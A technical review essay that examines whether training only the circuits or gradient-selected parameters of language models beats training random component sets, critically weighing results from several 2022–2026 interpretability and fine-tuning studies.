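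The last claim in the table is the hardest to support. Yavuz also tested questions with an intermediate step, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In three small models, copying the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question about the country made the model favour the intermediate answer (here "France") over the final answer ("Paris") in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the preference. A search outside the 12 neurons could have found more.

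A failed edit is no better as evidence that the edited part did not cause the behaviour. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined sign errors that language models make in mathematics. Several layers write the sign in the same direction, so the layers an edit misses can compensate for the ones it changes. In a Qwen model, other layers also push against the wrong sign. An edit at the right place can therefore fail because of the rest of the network.

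Méloux and colleagues suggest that one could accept an explanation that isn't unique if it makes correct predictions or lets people control the model. A developer who wants an agent to stop asking needless questions can use any location where the edit works and does no other damage. Someone who wants to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching 16 heads needs more than a successful edit to those heads, because training could change how truthful the model is through different ones.

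## Does it help to train only the parts that cause a behaviour?

Wang and Veitch could make a model more truthful by training an edit at any of several attention heads, and their probes did not predict which ones. Developers who restrict training usually work with much larger sets of components, where the choice might still matter. One common approach is to find the circuit behind a behaviour and train only that:

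1. Collect examples of the behaviour, often with contrasting prompts that do not trigger it.
2. Search the current model for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour.
3. Freeze every component outside the circuit.
4. Fine-tune the remaining components on examples of the wanted behaviour, usually mixed with examples of abilities the model should keep.

The developer would train only the parts of the agent that produce its needless questions. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (2025) describes a version of this approach for mathematical reasoning. The method collects cases where the model's reasoning goes wrong, trains a mask to identify the components that favour the correct answer, and updates only those components for a few steps.

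Developers who train only the components that cause a behaviour hope that the model will learn faster because the trainable weights are relevant to that behaviour, and that it will keep its other abilities because the rest of the model is frozen. But freezing most of a model may protect its other abilities whichever components are trained. A fair test therefore also needs to train randomly chosen components for comparison.

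### A circuit against a random set

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, ran this test on Mistral-7B. They counted each weight matrix as a component, with four in every attention head and two in every MLP layer, which makes a little over 4,000. The training loss combined a target task with OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions that stood for the abilities to preserve. They compared three ways of training:

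- Full training updated every component.
- Circuit training updated the 800 components in the circuit they found before training.
- Random training updated 800 randomly chosen components, with the same proportions of attention and MLP matrices as the circuit.

Matching the proportions matters because an MLP matrix in Mistral has over 100 times as many weights as a single head's matrix.

The target tasks were arithmetic, evaluating logical expressions, choosing the pronoun that fits a name, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and working out which noun fills a blank. The study also uses Llama-3-8B and has 15 datasets in total, but the three-way comparison covers only Mistral and these five tasks. Both kinds of restricted training beat full training on the five tasks, but circuit training had no substantial advantage over random training.

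On arithmetic, the researchers repeated the comparison with sets of 500 to 4,000 components. Accuracy stayed between 71% and 76% for circuits and between 72% and 75% for random sets. They report that circuits do better at 3,000 to 3,500 components, but the gap is no larger than the ordinary variation from one size to another. At that size the circuit contains nearly 80% of the model's components, so the method is close to full training, as they acknowledge.

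Chen and colleagues suggest that restricted training beats full training because fewer weights are easier to optimise. The size comparison offers little support for this explanation, since training randomly chosen components reached 75% with 800 components and 73% with 4,000, nearly the whole model. The advantage over full training is also unclear, because the paper states that arithmetic accuracy never exceeded its starting level but elsewhere reports that full training raised it by 32.6 points.

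Accuracy on OpenBookQA in these arithmetic runs was 24% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The runs therefore can't show which method better preserves other abilities, but they do show that training the circuit was no better than training a random set for learning arithmetic.

The random set also contained circuit components, though, since two sets of 800 drawn from a little over 4,000 share about 150 by chance. If a few dozen well-placed matrices are enough to learn the task, a random set this large would usually include enough of them. Comparing much smaller sets would be a stricter test of whether the choice matters.

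### Measuring whether a circuit moves

Chen and colleagues argue that this result occurs because circuits move during training. A developer who freezes everything outside the current circuit also freezes components that the model would later have relied on. They measured this movement by tracking circuits through ten passes over the training data.

They first measured the causal effect of each connection, or edge, between two components. The effect $I$ is the absolute change in the model's output scores when they patch that edge with its value from a contrasting prompt. If $\theta$ stands for the weights before training and $\theta'$ for the weights after it, the circuit distance is

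$$CD = \sum_{i \to j} \left| I_{\theta}(i \to j) - I_{\theta'}(i \to j) \right|$$

The researchers also divide by the largest range of effects so they can compare tasks. An invented example with three edges shows what the measure captures before this division.

| | Edge 1 | Edge 2 | Edge 3 | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 2 | 0 | |
| After training that strengthens the same edges | 8 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
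| After training that shifts the effect to another edge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The distance is 6 in both cases, but causal effects moved to different components in only one of them. A large circuit distance therefore shows that causal effects changed, but not that they moved.

Circuit stability measures how much a circuit depends on the examples used to find it. The researchers draw two random samples, each a fifth of the dataset, and find a circuit from each in the same model. Stability is the rank correlation between the two sets of edge effects. When the distance is large, they interpret high stability as a settled mechanism that has moved to new components, and low stability as one that is still being reorganised.

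The table gives their results for two tasks they classify as skills and two they classify as knowledge. Distances are in units of 0.00001.

| Dataset | Accuracy gained (points) | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Stability, attention | Stability, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction (continue a repeated sequence) | 23.6 | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reverse (reverse a list) | 33.6 | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
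| FEVER (facts) | 15.5 | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| zsRE (facts) | 18.5 | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that skills depend on attention circuits, which training changes readily, while knowledge depends on MLP circuits, which it leaves mostly unchanged. Circuits changed even when the model had answered every example correctly before training, though less than on tasks where its accuracy began below 40%. The amount of data made little difference. On one task, the attention distance was 1.57 with 500 training examples and 1.50 with 100,000.

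The results could also have other explanations. MLP distances were nearly twice as large for the skills as for the facts, so the difference between the tasks isn't confined to attention. The model also improved more on the skills, and causal effects may change more when a model learns more. The contrast between attention and MLPs depends on whether the researchers averaged the distance over edges. Their formula sums over edges, and Mistral has dozens of attention matrices for every MLP matrix. If they did not average, the typical MLP edge changed more than the typical attention edge.

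Noise could also explain some of the apparent movement in attention circuits. These circuits had lower stability, so two samples from the same model would already give somewhat different circuits. The study does not report the circuit distance between two such samples, so it is unclear how much movement would appear without any training. Circuit searches can also be erratic. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that adding edges to a circuit can make it match the full model less well on a given example.

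### Forgetting facts and forgetting a skill

Studies of unlearning, which trains a model to lose a piece of knowledge or an ability, often report that circuit-guided methods do much better than random ones. Chen and colleagues argue that this happens because researchers usually test removing knowledge, which is located in the more stable MLP circuits. They compared removing hazardous biology knowledge, measured on the WMDP-Bio test, with removing induction (for example, completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley"). They scored forgetting as 1 minus the accuracy on the removed task.

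| Training | Biology, forgetting | Biology, OpenBookQA accuracy | Induction, forgetting | Induction, OpenBookQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Circuit | 0.736 | 0.457 | 0.955 | 0.367 |

The circuit outperforms the random set by 2.0 points on biology and 0.3 points on induction. The researchers take the larger advantage on biology as support for their account. The circuit distances also fit that account, since both attention and MLP distances under full training were smaller for biology.

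A gap of 2 points is too small to support that interpretation. Even if the researchers tested all 1,273 biology questions in the benchmark, two equally good methods would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in four, assuming the scores are independent. They trained with five random seeds and describe the variation as narrow, but they report representative runs without saying how large the variation was. In a related run that trained only on induction, the circuit-trained model's accuracy changed by 7 to 28 points from each epoch to the next in the second half of training.

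Scores on both tests were also close to their limits. The biology questions have four options, so a model that has forgotten everything would score about 0.75, and the scores on induction can't exceed 1. These ceilings could hide a real advantage for the circuit. More importantly, the experiment was meant to explain why circuits do much better than random sets when the target is knowledge, but it found no large advantage to explain.

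The random control may also be weak for factual tasks. For zsRE, the circuit contained 56% of the model's MLP matrices. A random set with as many MLP matrices would include more than half of those in the circuit, so even a perfectly located circuit would have trouble outperforming it.

### Training the circuit that appears later

If the movement account is right, training should work better when the developer knows in advance which circuit the model will end up with. Chen and colleagues tested this on arithmetic. They trained the full model, found the circuit in the result, reset the model to its original weights, and trained only the components in that circuit. Accuracy on arithmetic and OpenBookQA was substantially higher than when they used the original circuit.

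This is the best evidence in the paper that a circuit's location matters for training, because a random set did not have the same advantage. But it covers only one task and doesn't establish that the arithmetic mechanism moved. Full training changes some components more than others, and a search of the trained model is likely to find components that training changed usefully. These would be good places to train even if the model still used the original circuit. Training the components whose weights changed most during the full run would be an informative comparison.

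The method doesn't save a developer any work, because it requires the full training run that circuit training is supposed to replace. For it to be useful, developers would have to predict the later circuit from the original model, and the researchers suggest that gradients might help with this.

### The same comparison in Llama

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, also found no benefit from circuit-guided fine-tuning. They used their software library, CircuitKIT, to train Llama-3.2-3B on 500 examples from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They updated either the 30% of components that a circuit method ranked highest, a random 30%, or the whole model, and kept everything else about the training the same.

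The table shows accuracy on 300 other questions and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and the model's perplexity was 11.05 before training. EAP applies attribution patching to edges, EAP-IG averages the gradients along a path, and IBCircuit learns a mask over the components.

| Circuit method | Accuracy: circuit / random / full | Perplexity: circuit / random / full |
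|---|---|---|
| IBCircuit | 69.7% / 66.7% / 67.7% | 12.1 / 11.7 / 14.2 |
| EAP-IG | 67.0% / 66.3% / 66.3% | 12.0 / 13.9 / 20.6 |
| EAP | 65.3% / 65.7% / 68.3% | 14.1 / 13.8 / 22.0 |

IBCircuit's 3-point lead over the random set amounts to nine questions. Across eight selection methods and two models, guided training scored an average of 0.1 points lower than random training. Restricting the training protected the model's general ability to predict text, but random sets protected it about as well as circuits. Seth and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from freezing 70% of the model, regardless of which parts are frozen.

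BoolQ may have been too easy to test whether it matters which components are trained. Before training, the model scored 75.5% under a standard evaluation but only 41.3%, worse than guessing, under the researchers' own. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from learning to answer in the expected format, which a model may be able to do by training almost any of its components. The choice of components might matter more when teaching the model something it could not already do.

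Circuits may be more useful for deciding what to freeze. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. Training on one task reduced performance on another more when the two tasks shared more components, as estimated by attribution patching. Freezing the shared components and training the rest recovered part of the lost performance. Given the CircuitKIT results, a useful comparison would be freezing a random set of the same size.

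### A faithful circuit can be a poor guide to pruning

Pruning, which deletes components to make a model smaller, gives a more severe test of whether a method has found the important parts. Seth and colleagues removed the 30% of attention heads and MLP blocks that each method ranked lowest, again using Llama-3.2-3B and BoolQ. They compared the results with each method's patching score. To compute this score, they keep the selected components active on the original prompt and patch everything else towards its value on a contrasting prompt. If $y$ is the model's preference for the right answer, the score is

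$$F = \frac{y_{\text{circuit}} - y_{\text{contrast}}}{y_{\text{original}} - y_{\text{contrast}}}$$

A score of 1 means the selected components reproduce the full model's behaviour. For example, if the preference is 4 on the original prompt, 0 on the contrasting prompt and 3 with only the circuit active, $F$ is 0.75.

| Ranking method | Accuracy kept after pruning | Perplexity after pruning |
|---|---|---|
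| Taylor (based on the loss gradient) | 102.7% | 93.6 |
| IBCircuit | 98.6% | 156.2 |
| EAP | 86.6% | 90.0 |
| EAP-IG | 57.1% | 35.5 |
| Random | 51.9% | 340,000 |

Across ten ranking methods, the correlation between the patching score and the accuracy kept after pruning was −0.78. Methods that better preserved the behaviour under patching tended to be worse for pruning.

Pruning removes a component's whole signal, whereas patching keeps whatever is the same on both prompts. Pruning a component can therefore harm the model even when patching it has no apparent effect, as with Yavuz's neurons for questions about capitals. But this can't be the whole explanation here, because the model pruned with EAP-IG predicted ordinary text better than any other pruned model, yet lost almost half its accuracy on BoolQ.

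The correlation comes from one model, one task and one seed, and some of the ten methods don't look for circuits. Seth and colleagues report that the correlation changes sign on other tasks. The result is a reason not to use patching scores to predict the effect of pruning, but it isn't evidence that less faithful circuits are generally better. When the researchers stored some components at lower numerical precision instead of pruning, the patching score had no clear relationship with accuracy (0.23), but a score based on ablation had a clear one (0.73).

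### Causal heads that stay where they were

If training usually changes which parts of a model cause a behaviour, a search after training should find different parts from a search before it. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, looked for such changes and found very few. They studied whether a model follows its prompt when the prompt contradicts a fact the model has memorised. For example, if a prompt states that the Space Needle is in Paris, the model should answer "Paris" when asked where the text places it.

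They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with nine recipes based on GRPO, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or DPO. In six of the trained models, they ablated each of the 336 attention heads separately and listed the eight with the largest effects. The gain in the table is the increase in the share of answers that follow the prompt, among those that follow either the prompt or the model's memory.

| Training recipe | Gain (points) | Top eight heads retained, 1.5B model | Top eight heads retained, 3B model |
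|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, reward for correct answers | 0.6 | 8 | 8 |
| GRPO, prompt that stresses evidence | 1.7 | 8 | not tested |
| SFT without contradictions | 2.5 | 7 | 8 |
| SFT, mixed examples | 4.7 | 7 | not tested |
| SFT, mostly contradictions | 6.3 | 7 | 8 |
| DPO | 9.2 | 7 | 8 |

Two random sets of eight heads out of 336 would share 0.2 heads on average. High overlap could still arise if the same heads mattered for every task, so the researchers also located the top eight heads for recalling facts without a contradictory prompt. None of them were among the original model's top eight for following the prompt. Ablating the prompt-following heads lowered the model's preference for the prompt's answer by 6.76 but lowered recall by only 0.35.

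The GRPO results are weak evidence about whether training changes the set of heads, because the behaviour hardly changed. GRPO also had little training signal, because the rewards within a group barely differed for 61% of the training questions. The DPO results are stronger evidence, because DPO raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 58.6% to 96.4% on data similar to the training data, yet seven of the eight heads stayed the same. Gupta and Gupta found the same overlap with three other DPO seeds and in a 7B model.

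Before training, they also calculated a steering direction from the original model's average activations when it followed the prompt and when it followed its memory. During DPO, the cosine similarity between this direction and the corresponding one in the trained model stayed at 0.968 or higher, where 1 means identical directions. Adding the direction to the original model's activations recovered 35% of DPO's gain without noticeable side effects.

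Subtracting the original direction from the DPO-trained model cut the rate of following the prompt to 42.5%, compared with 70.1% for a random direction of the same size. Some of this drop came from answers that followed neither source. The trained model still depends on the original direction, but adding more of it explains only a third of DPO's gain.

### What could reconcile the two findings?

The findings disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. Circuit distance adds up changes in the strength of every edge, while the audit checks whether the strongest heads are still the strongest. If training doubled the effect of all eight heads, the circuit distance would be large, but the list of top heads would stay the same. Heads can also stay important while exchanging information with different components.

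In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found this pattern when they trained models on arithmetic and other mathematical tasks that the models initially did badly. The components in the circuits stayed largely the same, but the edges between them changed at two to three times the rate. Some of this difference is built into the comparison, because a component with ten edges stays in the circuit even if nine of them disappear.

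Wang and colleagues also used the changes to guide training, giving LoRA corrections a higher rank in layers where more edges had changed. This improved performance by an average of 2.46% over standard LoRA with a similar number of weights. Like the later-circuit test on arithmetic, the method relies on comparing the model before and after fine-tuning, so the result is better evidence for using information about how circuits change than for using the original circuit alone.

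Another possible explanation is that the tasks required different amounts of learning. The Qwen model already followed the prompt in more than half of the contradictory cases, so DPO could build on an existing ability. Similarly, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) reports that models trained on mathematics became better at tracking which object is where, using largely the same circuit as before training. Learning a new ability might involve more components. In Chen and colleagues' data, circuits did change more when the model began with low accuracy.

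*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports attention heads that appear only in the circuits of models trained to reason, including after SFT and GRPO. These heads could be new causal parts. But a circuit search leaves out any head whose effect is below a threshold, so they could also have been just below it before training and become slightly stronger. Comparing each head's effect before and after training, instead of only whether it is in the circuit, would distinguish these cases.

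The amount and kind of training probably matter too. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracked the heads that make verbs agree with their subjects during the initial training of several models. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 were responsible for almost all of this behaviour early on, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. None of the models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and step 143,000, and the most important heads often changed after the behaviour had settled.

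Skills don't always move to different parts of a model during training, even the type that Chen and colleagues consider most mobile. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) identified five induction heads in a model with 124 million weights, then followed them as training continued on a different but similar collection of web text. All five kept their role for the 8,000 steps studied. The original training was already well advanced, and induction was still useful on the new text, so this is an easier test of whether heads keep their roles than fine-tuning on a new task would be.

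Researchers can also change a circuit's size on purpose. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a procedure that removes components and retrains the rest so that fewer are needed for a chosen behaviour. In 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, the resulting circuit was smaller than a similarly accurate one found in the original model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same search without retraining usually did worse. Whether a circuit changes during training therefore depends partly on the training objective.

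The original circuit doesn't have to move for random sets to train as well as circuits. Edits to truthfulness and to facts often worked in places that probes or traces had not singled out. If many places can produce the new behaviour, a random fifth of a model will contain plenty of them.

An experiment in the audit's setting could separate these explanations. Gupta and Gupta trained whole models and did not try training only the eight heads they had located. Comparing the results of training those eight with the results of training many random sets of eight would test circuit-guided training in a case where the causal heads are known to stay in place. If the random sets still did as well, movement of the causal heads could not be the reason.

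## When does it help to train the parts with the largest gradients?

Fine-tuning circuits in Mistral and Llama worked no better than fine-tuning random sets, but most of those sets contained at least a fifth of the model's components. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) tested much smaller sets and chose them by gradient instead of causal effect.

The researchers used LoRA's correction $BA$, but left $A$ at its random starting values and trained only $k$ entries (individual numbers) of the $B$ matrices. When only a few entries can be trained, $B$ is the better choice because it starts at zero, and changing $A$ has no effect while $B$ is zero. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the $B$ matrices have 20.6 million entries, and the researchers often trained 10,000 of them, or about 0.05%.

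They gave every entry two scores. If $g_{n,ij}$ is the gradient for entry $(i,j)$ on example $n$, and there are $N$ examples, then

$$\hat{S}_{ij} = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_{n,ij}\right| \qquad\qquad \hat{F}_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_{n,ij}^2$$

$\hat{S}$ is the size of the mean gradient, so it is high only when the examples tend to push the entry in the same direction. $\hat{F}$ is the mean squared gradient, which doesn't depend on direction. An entry with gradients of 2, 2, 2 and 2 has an $\hat{S}$ of 2 and an $\hat{F}$ of 4, while one with gradients of 6, −6, 6 and −6 has an $\hat{S}$ of 0 and an $\hat{F}$ of 36. Ye's gradient importance score is closer to $\hat{F}$, because it also averages the sizes of the gradients without their signs.

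Scoring used 50 examples and took less than ten seconds. The researchers then trained the $k$ highest-scoring entries in the whole model and compared the results with those from training $k$ entries drawn at random. They call the highest-scoring entries a circuit, but do not mean that these entries can perform a task by themselves.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The table shows accuracy in percent. The supervised runs (SFT) used Alpaca, a set of instructions with example responses, and their score is the average across seven general benchmarks. The GRPO runs rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH-500 contains harder problems.

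| Training and test | Model | Before | Full LoRA | Random entries | Highest $\hat{S}$ | Highest $\hat{F}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, general benchmarks | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.0 | 62.4 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 62.1 |
| SFT, general benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.9 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| GRPO, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.5 | 62.8 | 9.8 | 64.2 | 63.2 |
| GRPO, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-3B | 62.1 | 71.9 | 62.3 | 70.6 | 73.6 |
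| GRPO, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 79.3 | 87.6 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 86.3 |
| GRPO, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 74.6 | 55.2 | 74.8 | 76.0 |
| GRPO, MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6 | 50.8 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 51.0 |

Under SFT, training randomly chosen entries gave Qwen2.5-1.5B most of the improvement that full LoRA did. The paper reports one exception, a difficult science test on which it puts gradient-chosen entries 10 points ahead of random ones. Its scores don't support this. Random entries scored 41.1%, the entries with the highest $\hat{S}$ scored 43.3%, which is 2.2 points higher, and those with the highest $\hat{F}$ scored 31.1%, which is 10 points lower.

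Under GRPO, training random entries barely improved the Qwen models, while training the chosen entries worked about as well as full LoRA. The result for Qwen2.5-1.5B looks the most dramatic but is the hardest to interpret. Much of the gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected format, because the grader checks for the answer after a particular marker, and another part of the paper gives the untrained model's accuracy as 44.5% instead of 9.5%. This is less of a concern for the larger models, which began with much higher accuracy.

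Training random entries sometimes worked under GRPO. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, it produced nearly all of the gain on MATH-500. But on GSM8K it lowered the same model's accuracy from 70.4% to 67.9%, while training the chosen entries raised it to between 72% and 74%.

Sehanobish and Lovering conclude that the choice of entries matters under GRPO and matters little under SFT. However, their main comparison changes both the training method and the data. In an appendix that reports SFT on GSM8K with 5,000 entries, the contrast mostly disappears, because the choice matters under SFT too in two of the three models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, random entries reached 13.2%, compared with 62% to 64% for the chosen ones. In Qwen2.5-3B, random entries reached 62.9%, less than a point above the untrained model, compared with 66% to 68% for the chosen ones. Random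 entries came close to the chosen ones only in Qwen3-4B, at 78.2% compared with about 79%.

These SFT results are harder to interpret because the chosen and random entries were not always scaled equally. LoRA multiplies $BA$ by a fixed number, which in the Alpaca runs was 32 for the chosen entries and 1 for the random ones. Random entries still did well on Alpaca, but if they also had the smaller multiplier on GSM8K, that could explain why they failed there. Under GRPO the multipliers were equal, and random entries still failed in the two smaller Qwen models across a wide range of multipliers and budgets of 1,000 to 10,000 entries.

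The budget matters under SFT too. On another set of instructions, training random entries in Qwen2.5-1.5B came close to full LoRA only with a budget of 500,000 entries, or 2.4% of $B$. This helps reconcile these results with the circuit experiments, which used much larger random sets.

### Why do random entries fail?

The researchers attribute this to GRPO's gradients pointing in different directions from one step to the next. Suppose an entry takes 100 steps of one unit each. If every step goes the same way, the entry moves 100 units. If a coin toss decides each direction, it typically ends up about 10 units from where it started. With 60 steps up and 40 down, it moves 20 units, so even a slight preference for one direction takes it farther than random steps typically would.

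They measured this by the cosine similarity between gradients at different steps, where 0 means unrelated directions.

| Model | SFT, MATH | GRPO, MATH | SFT, GSM8K | GRPO, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61 | −0.03 | 0.78 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.96 | 0.41 |

GRPO gives a noisier signal than SFT because it learns from a few sampled answers, each marked only right or wrong, whereas SFT compares every token with a worked solution. According to Sehanobish and Lovering, SFT can therefore train almost any set of entries, but GRPO makes progress only on entries with consistent gradients.

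Several of their results don't fit this explanation well. Training random entries failed in the 7B model on GSM8K even though its GRPO gradients were fairly well aligned, at 0.41. Choosing entries by $\hat{F}$ worked as well as choosing them by $\hat{S}$, although $\hat{F}$ doesn't measure whether the gradients agree in sign. The researchers computed both scores from the supervised loss, even for the GRPO runs, so they never selected entries for having consistent GRPO gradients.

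Another difficulty is that in GRPO runs that trained all of $B$, the chosen entries moved only about 1.2 to 1.4 times as far as random ones. When the researchers trained only random entries, those entries changed by a similar total amount to the chosen ones, but the model's predictions hardly changed.

A simpler explanation is that moving some entries changes the loss more than moving others by the same amount. For a small movement, the loss changes by roughly the gradient times the distance moved. The Adam optimizer tends to move weights by similar amounts regardless of gradient size, and the top entries had scores 100 to 1,000 times the median. If two entries each move by 0.001 and their gradients are 1 and 0.005, the first changes the loss 200 times as much. Noise could still contribute by limiting how far every entry moves, so that only the most sensitive ones have a noticeable effect.

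### Where are the chosen entries?

In the 3B and 7B Qwen base models, between 70% and 98% of the chosen entries were in the first five layers. They were also concentrated in certain kinds of matrix. The value matrices, which determine what information an attention head copies, contain 0.9% of all entries but 21% to 39% of those with the highest $\hat{S}$.

The random control therefore differed from the chosen set in its layers and matrix types as well as its individual entries. A fairer control would draw random entries from the same matrices. Individual entries also seem to matter, since choosing whole rows of $B$ by their squared gradients, with about the same budget, raised Qwen2.5-1.5B to only 41.6% on GSM8K under GRPO, compared with 63% to 64% from choosing single entries.

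Which entries are chosen also depends on the random values in $A$. Adding a random change as large as $A$ itself left only 42% to 54% of the chosen entries the same. With completely new values for $A$, the choice of layers and matrix types changed much less than the choice of entries.

Most of the chosen entries were in early layers, but the trained models' predictions differed most from the original model's in later layers. Sehanobish and Lovering measured the difference by converting the residual stream after each layer into a list of likely next tokens. An early change passes through every later layer, which can amplify it, so the place where predictions change most does not reliably show where training changed the weights. The concentration in early layers did not appear in the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B, where only 18% of the entries with the highest $\hat{S}$ were in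 early layers.

### What does removing the chosen entries test?

To test whether the scores identify entries that matter, the researchers trained all of $B$ with GRPO, set a fraction of the entries to zero, and measured accuracy. They repeated this for fractions from 0.1% to 75%, zeroing either the entries with the highest $\hat{F}$ or random ones. The last column gives the largest difference in accuracy between these two choices at any fraction.

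| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Accuracy with full LoRA | Largest extra loss from removing high-$\hat{F}$ entries (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 49.4% | 62.8% | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 62.2% | 72.0% | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 52.8% | 74.4% | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 85.2% | 2.5 |

Entries with high scores carried more of what the adapter had learned than random entries did. The evidence is weaker than the peak figures suggest, because the researchers compared against one random order and reported the largest of nine gaps. The largest gap can also come from removing far more than the 0.05% of entries that was enough for training. With $\hat{S}$, for example, the largest gap on MATH in the 7B model came from removing 75%.

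The knockout test is causal, as Sehanobish and Lovering say, but it concerns the change that training made. Before training, every entry of $B$ is zero, so removing one has no effect and its causal importance in the original model is zero, however large its gradient is. The 7B model's 52.8% accuracy on MATH before training comes from the frozen weights, which the test leaves unchanged.

The same distinction applies to the agent that asks needless questions. If a developer trains an adapter that stops the questions, and removing part of the adapter brings them back, the correction depends on that part. To find which components caused the questions, the developer would need to use ablation or patching on the original model.

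### Predicting where a circuit will be after training

Gradients might still help to locate the parts of a model that will cause its behaviour only after training. Researchers got better results from training the arithmetic circuit they had found in an already trained Mistral than from training the original circuit, but finding the later circuit took a full training run. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues suggest that gradients could predict the later circuit before that run.

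Their evidence is that training shifted causal effects less when they used gradients to choose the components. On arithmetic, three gradient-based methods gave circuit distances of 1.27 to 1.31, compared with 1.55 for a method that learns a mask over the connections. Accuracy hardly differed, at 73% for attribution patching and 74% for the mask. On choosing the right pronoun for a name, attribution patching had the smallest distance and the highest accuracy (91%, compared with 84% for the mask).

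A small distance is weak evidence that the gradients predicted anything, because it could also mean that training changed the mechanism less. Random sets of components in the same study gave distances of 1.21 to 1.41 on arithmetic. The gradient-based values fall inside that range, so they provide no evidence of prediction.

Three of the same researchers then developed a method to make the prediction directly. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, estimate what attribution patching would show after fine-tuning:

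1. Fine-tune briefly on 1% of the data at 1% of the normal learning rate. The change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, gives the direction of training.
2. Calculate each component's attribution score $E$ in the original model, and how quickly that score changes as the weights move along $\Delta\theta$.
3. Extrapolate to a point $K$ times as far along the same line.
4. Repeat for ten values of $K$, average the predicted scores, and rank the components.

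If $\theta$ is the original set of weights and $S$ is the gradient of a component's score with respect to the weights, the prediction is

$$E_{\text{trained}} \approx E(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\right]\cdot K\Delta\theta$$

For example, suppose a component has a score of 0.2, which rises by 0.01 per small step at the start of the line and by 0.03 per step at the end. The average rate is 0.02, so its predicted score after 20 steps is 0.2 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.6. This is higher than the score of a component that stays at 0.5, so a developer who looked only at the original model would rank the two in the wrong order.

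The researchers tested the ranking by using it to guide the training of Mistral-7B. They either updated the top 20% of individual weights or gave higher LoRA ranks to matrices that were higher in the ranking. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice arithmetic.

| Basis for the choice | Top 20% of weights | LoRA ranks |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 15.7% | 71.8% |
| Random | 43.8% | 76.4% |
| Attribution patching in the original model | 55.8% | 83.5% |
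| Attribution patching after the brief training run | 87.2% | 99.6% |
| Predicted scores | 98.8% | 100.0% |

The predicted scores gave the best results, but attribution patching after the brief training run came close without any extrapolation. Its large improvement over attribution patching in the original model is puzzling, because such a light training run should barely change the attribution scores. Full training scored only 15.7%, which suggests that the training settings suited it badly. On logical expressions, every way of assigning LoRA ranks scored at least 99.6%, which leaves almost nothing to compare. The extrapolation had a clearer advantage on arithmetic with more digits or steps.

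The method assumes that training continues in roughly its initial direction. This is plausible for SFT, given the high cosine similarities in the Qwen models, but much less so for GRPO, where successive gradients were often unrelated. Chen and colleagues tested only SFT on tasks with very short answers, and the best range for $K$ depended on the task.

### Choosing whole layers

The idea of retraining only part of a network predates these methods. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022), Lee, Chen and colleagues found that retraining a few layers could match or beat retraining the whole network when new data differed from the original training data. That left the problem of how to choose the layers.

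Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, tested gradients as a way to choose which parts of a model to train, using ResNet-18, a small image classifier. The network has seven groups of layers, and the method retrains the three with the largest gradients on images that the network misclassifies. An earlier version of the paper presented this as a success because it corrected a few more errors than it introduced. Pasichnyk then retrained all 35 possible sets of three groups from the same starting point.

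The gradient-based choice ranked 11th of the 35 sets, which a random choice could easily match. It corrected a net 7 of 453 errors, while the best set corrected 18 and the worst added 20. Sets that included the group with the largest gradient corrected a net 6.2 errors on average, while the others added 1.4.

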